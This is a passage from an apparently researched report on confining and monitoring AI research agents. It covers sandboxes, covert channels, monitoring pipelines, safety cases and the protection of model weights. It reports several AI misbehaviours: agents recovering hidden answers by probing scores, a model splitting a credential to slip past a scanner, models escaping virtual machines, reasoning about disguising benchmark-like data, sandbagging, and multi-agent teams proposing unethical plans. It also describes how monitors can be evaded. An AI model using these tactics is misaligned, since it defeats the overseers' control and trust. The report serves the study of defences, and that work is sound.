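Evidence about one agent may also not apply to a team. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks, each involving a conflict between a business goal and ethics. In ten of the tasks, the agents worked as consultants on problems based on actions US federal agencies had taken against companies. In the other two, they wrote software, such as a news recommender that attracted more views if it promoted misinformation.

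In one of the consulting tasks, a regional bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. A single agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable customers because this would be predatory lending, and instead suggested programmes to improve customers' financial health. On scales from 0 to 1, it scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. A team of agents running on the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas and automatically offering to refinance their loans. According to Shen and colleagues, the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

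AI models scored the consulting proposals and gave refusals high marks for ethics. Single agents refused more often than teams, but this accounted for only about 22% of the difference in their ethics scores. Human raters, who didn't know which proposals came from teams, also gave teams lower ethics scores, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found two likely reasons. When a manager agent split up a task, an agent that only had to prepare financial projections tended not to consider whether the whole plan was ethical. Some agents did raise concerns, but others ignored their emails and then stopped including them. Reviewers on the software teams often ran the existing tests and approved the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own work. A research team could lose a safety rule in the same way. If the manager has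 a rule that nobody may touch the scoring server but leaves it out of one agent's instructions, that agent may treat the server as just another way to finish its task.

The results depend heavily on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and almost disappeared on a task about hospital treatment, but it stayed at 0.14 on news recommendations. Shen and colleagues mostly found no such gap with OpenAI's models. The tasks measured business ethics, so they are only indirect evidence about sabotage or escape. Still, a developer who finds that one agent behaves well shouldn't assume that a team will. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* likewise argues that a group of agents doesn't necessarily have the safety properties of its members.

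### How much usefulness confinement costs

Confinement can make an assistant less useful. An agent without internet access can't look up a new paper, and one that needs approval for every command spends much of its time waiting. If the restrictions make an assistant much less useful, a developer racing competitors will be tempted to loosen them.

In a small test, Chen and colleagues repeated their search for ways to reduce sycophancy, removing one part of the agents' set-up at a time. Removing internet access had no detectable effect. Removing the forum where the agents posted their findings reduced the share of the gap they closed from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the literature survey reduced it from 29.4% to 20.7%.

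This is encouraging, because internet access is one of the riskiest things a developer can give an agent. But Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once, and call the result suggestive. Sycophancy is also a well-studied problem, and the agents without internet access still had a survey that other agents had compiled from the web. Losing web access might hurt an agent's work more on a newer problem. The test also suggests that some restrictions would make agents less effective. For example, the shared forum helped the agents, but a forum can also spread one agent's bad idea to the others.

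Developers can make up for some of the loss by paying for more agent-hours. If confined agents do 80% as much useful work per hour, a developer needs 25% more agent-hours for the same result. At the $22 per agent-hour of Anthropic's April experiment, work that used to cost $22 would cost $27.50, a small price for avoiding an irreversible mistake. But extra agents don't help when each step has to wait for a person to approve the one before. Such delays are probably the main drawback of confinement, and developers can reduce them by requiring approval only for actions that could do serious harm.

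### Can any box hold a superintelligence?

Critics also object that confinement will fail against a system far more intelligent than people. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines a case favourable to confinement, an "oracle" AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. One reason is that people have to read the answers, and a sufficiently persuasive system could talk them into letting it out or doing what it wants, however secure the computer is.

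Alfonseca and colleagues made a more formal argument in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). Suppose somebody writes a checker that can always tell whether a program will harm people. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Take any program T, such as one that looks for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one.
2. Write a new program that runs T and does something harmful if T ever stops.
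3. The new program is harmful only if T stops, so the checker's verdict on it also reveals whether T stops.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out correctly for every T. The checker therefore can't exist.

The proof is correct, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no checker can give the right answer for every possible program. Developers can still use a checker that rejects whatever it can't prove safe, including some harmless programs. Dalrymple's gatekeeper works this way, so it rejects some useful plans. The proof is also about predicting harm, so it doesn't show that an AI could get through a particular physical barrier. The worry about persuasion is more serious in practice, because people have to read an assistant's work to use it.

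The usual reply is that confinement only has to hold assistants less capable than a superintelligence, which would help align their successors before those successors become too capable to confine. Buhl and colleagues, for instance, wrote their safety case for an agent that is only slightly superhuman. Dalrymple can't rely on this reply as much, because his 2023 proposal was to keep superintelligent capabilities in a box. He has to rely on the narrow output and the proof requirement instead.

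This reply works well for the early rounds but gets weaker as the assistants improve. The last assistants before the hand-over would be the most capable ones that people still need to confine, and people would have to recognise when the box is no longer strong enough. Kumari reports that OpenAI already finds it harder to determine exactly how capable a model is. UK AISI found that some models can deliberately do badly on tests when prompted to. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for models that reasoned about doing so unprompted and found none, though it acknowledges that its monitors could have missed some cases. Developers therefore can't wait for a test to show that a model is too capable for its box, and should build the box for a more capable model than they think they have.

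## How research agents are isolated and monitored

In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to let another person's program work on confidential data without the program passing that data on. Blocking files and messages isn't enough, because a program can also leak information through effects that nobody intended as outputs. Suppose a shop runs its accounts through a tax program that a thief wrote. The program can't send anything, but it can signal a 1 by keeping the processor busy for a second and a 0 by staying idle for a second. Another program on the same computer can read the signal by timing its own work, which slows down when the processor is busy. At one bit per second, a 16-digit card number, which is about 54 bits, would leak in under a minute.

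Lampson called this a covert channel. He also warned that a program could hide information in a legitimate output, such as the bill for its services. A research agent could leak information out of its sandbox in either way, and information the developer wants to hide from it, such as the answers to a test, can also leak in. Nobody can close every channel, because an agent without outputs is useless. Developers instead put up several barriers and try to ensure that getting past one isn't enough.

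### What each barrier stops

An agent assigned to train a small model to be more honest has to write code, run it on a GPU and find out how the trained model scored.

A sandbox gives the agent its own files and programs, so if its code deletes everything it can reach, other people's work survives. But software enforces the sandbox, and software has flaws. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped when they hit such a barrier, while a new model for long-running tasks often kept trying and once found a flaw after an hour. If an agent that keeps trying has a 1% chance of finding a way out in any given hour, it has a 63% chance over 100 hours (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

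According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now also isolates training workloads in virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems. An agent that breaks out of the sandbox still has to break out of the virtual machine.

Network limits reduce what an agent can do if it gets out. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out a rule, in place since August, that taking over one workload or supporting service should not give an agent access to the internet or to other internal networks. By November, the company considered training frontier models responsible only if it was done without live internet access. Agents still need software and documents, so developers have to supply stored copies, and the service that supplies them becomes a possible way out.

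The agent also needs credentials, the keys and passwords that open other services. A key that only reads one dataset limits misuse to that dataset, while a researcher's own login lets the agent reach everything she can. OpenAI says it is reducing standing privileges, permissions that stay active even when nobody needs them. Narrow credentials can't prevent an agent from misusing the access its task requires, so an agent that has to write training data can still write bad data.

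Records let people find out what an agent did, but they don't stop it. Wen and colleagues kept important logs outside the sandboxes so that agents couldn't delete them by accident. OpenAI recommends storage in which records can't be changed once written, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. An agent can still write misleading notes in such a record, and the record is useful only if somebody reads it.

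Human approval can stop a harmful action before it happens, but it takes a lot of attention. If an agent runs a command every 30 seconds and an engineer needs 10 seconds to judge each one, she can supervise three agents and do nothing else. The roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform would need about 10,000 engineers at that rate. Developers can limit approval to sensitive actions, but then something else has to monitor the rest.

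Developers test the barriers by attacking them. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported in October that these models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate across isolated tasks. Communication across isolated tasks is close to the problem Lampson described.

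It is good that OpenAI's own models found these weaknesses first, but a later attack that finds nothing shows only that the attacking models couldn't find a way out. The barriers have to hold the next model, which will probably be better at finding one. Under OpenAI's training guidelines, developers would narrow this gap in ability by attacking the barriers with intermediate versions of the model they are training.

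All of this takes time. In August, a significant number of OpenAI's research workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments. The company moved safety and alignment work first, so the delay had less effect on the research that these agents are meant to help with.

### One experiment, from proposal to score

The two Anthropic studies of research agents show how some of these barriers work together. Suppose an agent in the August study is trying to make a small model less sycophantic. According to Chen and colleagues, the harness, the software that connects the agent to its tools, first gives it a briefing that names the scored benchmarks but contains no test questions. The briefing mentions another, hidden benchmark without naming it. Once the agent has written its short paper, the two AI monitors check its code before it runs, and no person has to approve the code. The agent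 then trains the model and leaves the new weights for the evaluator, which runs under a separate user account and returns only scores. The operating system doesn't let the agent's account read the hidden benchmark.

Restricting access to the hidden benchmark with file permissions is much safer than telling the agent not to look, because the operating system enforces permissions even if the agent ignores its instructions. But if the agent found a flaw in the operating system that gave it administrator rights, it could probably still read the benchmark.

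In the April experiment, Wen and colleagues removed the correct answers for the training and test examples from the agents' sandboxes, but the answers still leaked through the PGR that the scoring server returned.

If a test has 1,000 two-choice questions, and the weak teacher gets 600 right and the fully supervised model gets 800 right, each additional correct answer raises PGR by 1/200, or 0.005. An agent can change one prediction, resubmit, and learn the correct answer from whether the score rises or falls. Agents in the experiment did this for the five examples they were least sure about. Like the bill in Lampson's note, the score was a legitimate output that carried more information than its designers intended.

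The server could round the score to make single answers harder to recover, but that would also hide small real improvements. The August study avoided much of the problem by having agents submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, because it is hard to change a model's answer to one unseen question without changing others. Agents could still exploit the scores, for example by repeating a run until it scored well by luck.

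Removing the answers doesn't remove every clue to them. On the mathematics task in April, agents noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. A sandbox can't prevent this, because the agents need the data to do their work.

Isolating the agents from each other also makes it harder for them to use each other's findings. Wen and colleagues tried three ways for agents to share findings. Two let an agent query a remote database, and the third copied all the findings into every agent's sandbox. The third worked best, because agents came across useful results they wouldn't have known to search for. But it also spreads anything one agent writes to all the others, including a mistake or a harmful instruction.

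On the whole, these harnesses protect the score better than they protect the outside world. The August agents could search the web throughout their runs, and a separate user account is a fairly ordinary precaution. These restrictions were probably adequate for agents that weren't trying hard to get around them, but more capable or determined agents would need stronger barriers.

### Watching whole sessions

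Safety controls for AI assistants have mostly checked one action at a time. This works less well when an agent runs for hours or days, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to something nobody would have approved. In July, OpenAI described a case in which a scanner blocked a credential and the model got past the scanner by splitting the credential into disguised pieces and reassembling them later.

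After such incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the whole session, can pause it and alerts the user. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. The replays covered only a small set of known cases, so they are weaker evidence that the safeguards would catch new kinds of misbehaviour.

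False alarms also make monitoring difficult. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 sessions a day and an agent tries to break out in ten of them. A monitor that catches 95% of these attempts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions will flag nine or ten attempts and about 1,000 harmless sessions. If a second, more careful monitor dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones, people have to review about 19 sessions, nine of which are real attempts. Together, the two monitors catch about 90% of the attempts, compared with 95% for the first alone.

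OpenAI monitors its models in stages. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. They pass suspicious cases to AI reviewers, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, investigating agents can then read the full transcript. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

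Monitoring limits harm only if somebody acts in time. OpenAI's August target was to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that by November a central control could stop a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of an order. Most of the delay therefore comes from noticing a problem and deciding how to respond.

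The system seems to be getting faster. It flagged a September incident within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But an agent with a one-gigabit connection could send out about 112 gigabytes in 15 minutes, so monitoring can't replace network limits. Outside reviewers found several weaknesses in the monitoring system as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

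### What written reasoning can reveal

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act. This can reveal an intention that the action doesn't. In the August study, one agent planned training examples that resembled a benchmark and wrote that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". Someone who saw only the examples might have taken them for ordinary training data.

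OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

Training can make a model harder to monitor. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 10,000 sessions, and its reasoning mentions the cheating in 90 of those. The developer then penalises every such mention in training. Afterwards, the model cheats in 60 of 10,000 sessions, and its reasoning mentions the cheating in six. Mentions of cheating have fallen by 93%, but cheating itself has fallen by 40%. OpenAI's guidelines would keep automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, so that training doesn't directly reward the model for hiding it.

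Monitorability may decline even without this mistake. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. As monitors miss more, a clean record becomes weaker evidence that no sabotage occurred. For example, if an agent sabotages 1% of its sessions and the monitor catches 95% of those, a session that passes has about a 0.05% chance of containing sabotage. If the monitor catches only 60%, the chance is about 0.4%, eight times as high.

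Detectors that examine a model's internal activity help because they don't depend on what the model writes. They may still miss kinds of misbehaviour they weren't trained to recognise, so OpenAI combines them with other safeguards. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. Once employees use the model for practical work, it may have access to the wider internet, Slack and internal code, and OpenAI relies more on alignment and system-level controls.

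A research agent that helps employees with experiments counts as internal deployment, so its safety depends more on its alignment, which alignment research has yet to establish. OpenAI monitors all internal uses that involve tools. A developer could also keep such an agent under the stricter rules used for training, at least for experiments that don't need wider access.

### Safety cases for training runs

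Developers have mostly used safety cases and similar assessments to decide whether to release a model. For research agents, assessment at release comes too late, because a model can act on real computers while it is still in training. OpenAI recognised part of this problem in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which called for safeguards before deploying models with High capability in a dangerous area and set further requirements for models at the Critical level.

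In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case. The Indian Express and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describe what the initial guidelines would involve:

- Agents and people check the training data, and graders penalise models that exploit the test environment.
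- Developers track whether the model recognises tests, and set thresholds that block the run.
- Security teams repeatedly attack the sandbox, the surrounding infrastructure and every service the model could touch.
- A live monitor looks for misaligned actions, and a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
- Several senior leaders review the safety case, and each can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run answer for the safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews.
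- Developers can trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for example as training data or to score other models.

The last item addresses the risk that a compromised agent's mistakes carry over into its successors. If Agent 1 turns out to have written flawed training data, the developer can find out which models learned from it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that AI developers use safety cases mainly to justify systems they have already built. The guidelines partly meet this objection by requiring the developer to make the safety argument before continuing the run.

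OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, but not internal or external deployment. They also focus more on good practices than on how to show that the remaining risk is low enough, so a developer could follow all of them and still not know how likely a run is to end in an escape.

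The vetoes are useful, but less so if all the leaders rely on the same document. Suppose each of four leaders has a 30% chance of noticing a serious flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is 76%. If the document leaves out the evidence of the flaw, all four may miss it.

Outside reviewers could help with this. The Russian news report *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to let independent organisations check whether the evidence supports its safety cases and whether the company met their conditions. In November the company signed agreements with four groups. One of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

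Another, Apollo Research, will test four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The fourth claim matters for the third, because detecting no attempts means little if models can hide their reasoning. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

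Altman made that promise in response to a similar one from Anthropic. Anthropic had also published sketches of safety cases in 2024, in which it wrote that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system. That is a more demanding standard than a list of practices, and the sketches left out the detailed measurements a full case would need. Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to AGI safety includes monitoring and access control as a second line of defence in case a model is misaligned, but it is a research plan rather than a condition for continuing a training run.

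AI developers may adopt shared rules. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. OpenAI has since proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. The focus at the first threshold would be monitorability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

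## Protecting the models from theft and misuse

Isolating a research agent doesn't help once someone has copied its weights. A thief with enough hardware to run 1,000 copies around the clock would get 24,000 agent-hours a day, 30 times as many as Anthropic's agents spent on the whole weak-to-strong experiment. The thief could also retrain the copies to stop refusing harmful requests.

Outside thieves, such as criminals or a foreign intelligence service, first have to break in. Insiders already have some of the access a thief needs. Customers can do harm with just the access they pay for. These groups can overlap, as when an intelligence service bribes an employee.

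A customer can copy part of a model's ability without access to the weights, by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training another model on them. This is called distillation. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a post from 30 September 2026 on disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign.

### RAND's five security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed the usual scale for weight security in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, they identified 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. They then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer should be able to resist:

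| Level | Attackers the developer should be able to resist |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Operations that those organisations treat as a top priority |

SL4 and SL5 involve the same attackers, but at SL5 they want the weights much more. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn the top level into requirements for data centres, describes attackers with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. It requires only that the defences could "plausibly" defeat them, so meeting SL5 does not guarantee that the weights are safe.

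The size of a large model's weights gives defenders an advantage. A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes, which a thief could copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, copying takes about 185 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice. But the thief could compress the weights to four bits per parameter and finish in about 46 days, or carry them out on a disk, so the limit helps only if the developer also has physical security.

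The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that the level each developer has reached isn't public and offers her own estimate. She adds that researchers' laptops sometimes still hold copies of weights, although she expects companies to eventually keep weights only in data centres.

Developers publish lists of their security controls. For unreleased weights, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists encryption, continuous monitoring, approval by several people and detailed logs, but it doesn't give a RAND security level. In August OpenAI added stronger encryption and weight protection for its most capable models, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra wherever the new controls weren't yet in place. Such lists show that a company takes the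 problem seriously, but they don't show whether a determined state could get past the controls.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, but the two belong to different scales. Since May 2025, Anthropic has excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers ASL-3 is meant to stop (Anthropic, 2026), whereas RAND's SL3 covers insider threats. The ASL-3 standard is therefore weaker against insiders, though Anthropic's actual defences may exceed it.

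A company acting alone probably cannot reach SL5. In a proposal published by the think tank IFP, some contributors to the RAND report argue for a national effort to reach it.

### What the companies promise

Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, tied each level of capability to a set of protections. The company committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

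Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. For models that can automate AI research, the policy recommends security roughly in line with SL4, but Anthropic makes no unconditional promise to reach that level itself. The company's own plan includes comprehensive logging of AI development, regular risk reports, and ambitious security research projects, which it had launched by April 2026.

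This distinction became important in November, when Anthropic said it had met the policy's threshold for automated AI research. By Anthropic's own account, the industry should now have security close to SL4, but the July version of the policy doesn't require the company to have it.

SL4 may not be enough either. The recommendation is meant to keep even teams backed by the most powerful states from using stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. On RAND's scale, SL4 stops those states' ordinary operations but not their top-priority ones, and stealing a model that can do the work of a research company could well become a top priority. The policy allows for this by recommending that developers prepare for the strongest plausible attacker who isn't bound by shared safety rules.

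Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their protections before continuing. These commitments don't cover a close race in which some competitors have weak security. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but a company would lose the most by pausing in a race like this.

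OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, requires safeguards before release for models with High capability, and also during development for models with Critical capability. OpenAI may lower these requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must then publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, since nobody could start a race to the bottom if every developer followed them, but they do little to stop OpenAI from lowering its safeguards almost to a competitor's level.

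The framework was least specific about the most dangerous models. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, two weeks before the company placed Astra at the Critical level, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was still to come. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in the meantime, but it was partly working out the rules while it developed the model.

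The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale more directly and recommends a security level for each dangerous capability. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind presents these levels as recommendations for the industry, because strong security at one developer does little good if a thief can take a similar model from another. All three companies therefore make some of their protection depend on what competitors do. Their reasoning is sound, but it means a reader can't tell from the policies alone how well any company will guard its weights when competition is close.

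### Employees who can already reach the model

Suppose 200 employees can copy a model's weights, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal them. The chance that at least one is willing is about 18%. If the developer requires two people to approve every copy, a theft needs at least two willing employees, and the chance of that is under 2%.

The improvement depends on the second person checking each request. An employee who says she needs the weights for an urgent experiment may persuade an honest colleague to approve the request. For ASL-3 security, Anthropic therefore planned to grant access only temporarily, with as few permissions as possible, and to require a written reason and confirmation on a physical security device. It also planned to give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights, and to plant fake weights that would set off an alarm if someone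 accessed them.

Anthropic's reasons for leaving sophisticated insiders out of ASL-3 made some sense in 2025. Anthropic was mainly concerned that many people would use an unguarded model to build chemical or biological weapons. People were more likely to get around the safeguards by tricking the model than by stealing its weights, and few employees were capable of stealing them. This argument is weaker for research agents, because a single thief who runs thousands of copies could do a great deal of research.

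An insider can misuse a model without copying anything. Employees often have internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and some can change the model itself. For instance, an employee could tell a team of research agents to train a version that secretly favours his own interests. If he describes this as a test of whether an audit can detect hidden loyalties, the agents may have no good way to tell that he is lying.

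Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers limit what every employee, including the chief executive, can do with it. This would likely require a written policy on internal use, monitoring, and separation of sensitive work. Anthropic also plans to have AI search its development logs for worrying behaviour by both people and AI systems. But logging doesn't really constrain a chief executive who can order staff to switch it off. To restrain the people in charge, a developer would need to give someone outside their control the power to see the records and object.

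### Giving customers different levels of access

Customers need access to the model, so the developer has to make harmful use difficult while keeping the model useful. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests. Classifiers, which are smaller models that sort text into categories, check requests and answers in real time. Slower monitors look for patterns across conversations.

Developers can relax these safeguards for people they trust. In 2024, Anthropic described a system in which it would assess how trustworthy a partner is and how beneficial the planned use would be before adjusting the usual safeguards. This vetting would partly make up for the weaker protection. The system matters for alignment research because Anthropic gives safety testing as an example of work that may need adjusted safeguards.

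In 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards. This lets a developer serve groups with different needs without training a separate model for each. The safeguards depend on keeping the weights secure, because classifiers and access rules run on the developer's servers and can't restrict someone who has stolen the weights.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra involved a sharper division. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

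- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems, and write working attacks for them without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company placed Astra at that level on 1 September. In tests led by experts, the model built a chain of attacks on a well-protected browser. When the browser opened a file, the attack escaped its sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

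OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but to restrict its advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first. More defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to Fortune (2026), the first testers include the US government and others who protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Outsiders therefore can't judge how well OpenAI chose the testers.

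A staged release gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can find them. Suppose Astra can find 100 flaws in a program that hospitals use. If defenders have three months to search first and fix 80 of them, attackers who later get similar abilities will find only the remaining 20. But if a competitor releases an equally capable model after one month, much of this benefit disappears.

OpenAI also made the widely available version harder to trick. On its tests of attempts to get forbidden cybersecurity help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts were independent and each had an 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. This estimate is rough because real attempts aren't independent and the tests measured only the model's refusals. Classifiers and monitors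 could stop some of the attempts that the model doesn't refuse, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

The safeguards also block legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse. OpenAI adds that this can affect long-running agent tasks and work that seems unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review a paused action and continue, but for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops.

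### Alignment researchers outside the companies

These restrictions cause problems for outside alignment researchers, because their work often looks like misuse. In the contest that Bowkis and colleagues propose, for instance, a model with good safeguards might refuse to hide errors in research papers, and a monitor might stop an agent that tried. Researchers who want to know whether a model would deceive people also have to study situations in which its safeguards don't intervene, because otherwise they will learn only that the safeguards work.

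Outsiders can do a lot with models that anyone can download, as the experiments with Qwen, Llama and Gemma show. But someone with access only to small models could have published one of the methods from Anthropic's April experiment without discovering that it made no measurable difference to Claude Sonnet 4. Only Anthropic can repeat the trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Opus 4.8, because outsiders can't get that version.

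Independent researchers also have less reason than a company's own staff to want a favourable answer. If only employees and approved partners can study the strongest models, a developer can choose who checks its work. Limited access also concentrates power, because a company gains an advantage over other researchers, competitors and perhaps governments if its own staff can use an unrestricted research agent and everyone else gets a weaker version. These are strong reasons to give more people access than a company would if it considered only theft.

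Each additional group is also another target. If each of 50 outside groups has a 1% chance per year of losing control of its access, the chance of at least one loss in a year is about 39%, compared with about 5% for five groups.

How bad a theft would be depends on what kind of access the group has. A developer can cancel a stolen login to a model on its servers and read the records to find out what happened, but it cannot recover a stolen copy of the weights. Developers can therefore give researchers access through the developers' servers much more freely than they can hand out weights. Server access is still risky for cybersecurity research, because a thief could use a stolen login to prepare a serious attack before anyone cancels it.

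Some experiments, such as retraining the model or examining its internal activity, require more access than a login provides. A developer could run these experiments on its own computers and return only the results, much as the evaluator in the August study returned only scores. This would be slower for the researcher, and the developer would see every experiment, including those meant to show that its safety claims are wrong. An independent body could host the model instead, but it would need security as good as the developer's.

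OpenAI has taken a small step in this direction. When it announced that Astra might reach the Critical level, it said government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test the model, and that it would recommend security controls to outside partners running risky evaluations. This could allow useful research, but OpenAI still selects the researchers.

### When safety research also speeds up capabilities

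Even a perfectly secure and well-behaved research agent can produce results that make AI more dangerous. If a developer replaced the safety benchmarks in the August study with benchmarks of programming or hacking skill, much of the same system would work to make models more capable.

Weak-to-strong training is also useful for both alignment and capabilities research. A model that learned to judge alignment research better than its human teachers could probably also choose more promising capabilities experiments. Some safety methods can be used to produce the behavior they are meant to prevent. For example, a system that generates conversations to test when a model flatters its users also produces the examples someone would need to train a more flattering model.

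Protecting weights doesn't keep such methods from spreading. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five security levels to "algorithmic insights", the methods and know-how that improve AI systems, and counts 44 ways to steal them. RAND researchers note that these insights are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A thief who needs 185 days to send out 2 terabytes could send a one-page description of a training method over the same connection in a fraction of a second, or describe it to someone in person.

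Companies can limit how many people know a method. Since July, Anthropic has had to share its fully unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees rather than everyone with ordinary clearance, partly because it wanted to separate sensitive information more strictly as it grew. But secrecy hinders safety work, because developers can't use a fix that a competitor keeps secret, and outsiders can't find the mistakes in it.

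The best publication policy probably depends on the result. A fix for a well-known failure, such as sycophancy, is likely to help other developers more than it helps people who want to do harm. A way to make research agents twice as productive would help nearly all AI research, so publishing it could speed up capabilities more than alignment. Weak-to-strong methods are harder to classify. Anthropic published the code and data from its April experiment, which lets others check the result. But anyone who improves the agents' method can also use it to train more capable models on tasks that people judge poorly.

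## Confinement failures in 2026 and their effect on research

In the best-documented confinement failures of 2026, developers were testing their own agents, mostly on hacking tasks, and the agents got into other people's computers. No thief or malicious customer was involved. Some agents broke through barriers meant to stop them, while others used openings left by mistake. A developer can close such an opening by checking the configuration, but a barrier that agents can break needs to be strengthened or backed by another.

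### The attack on Hugging Face

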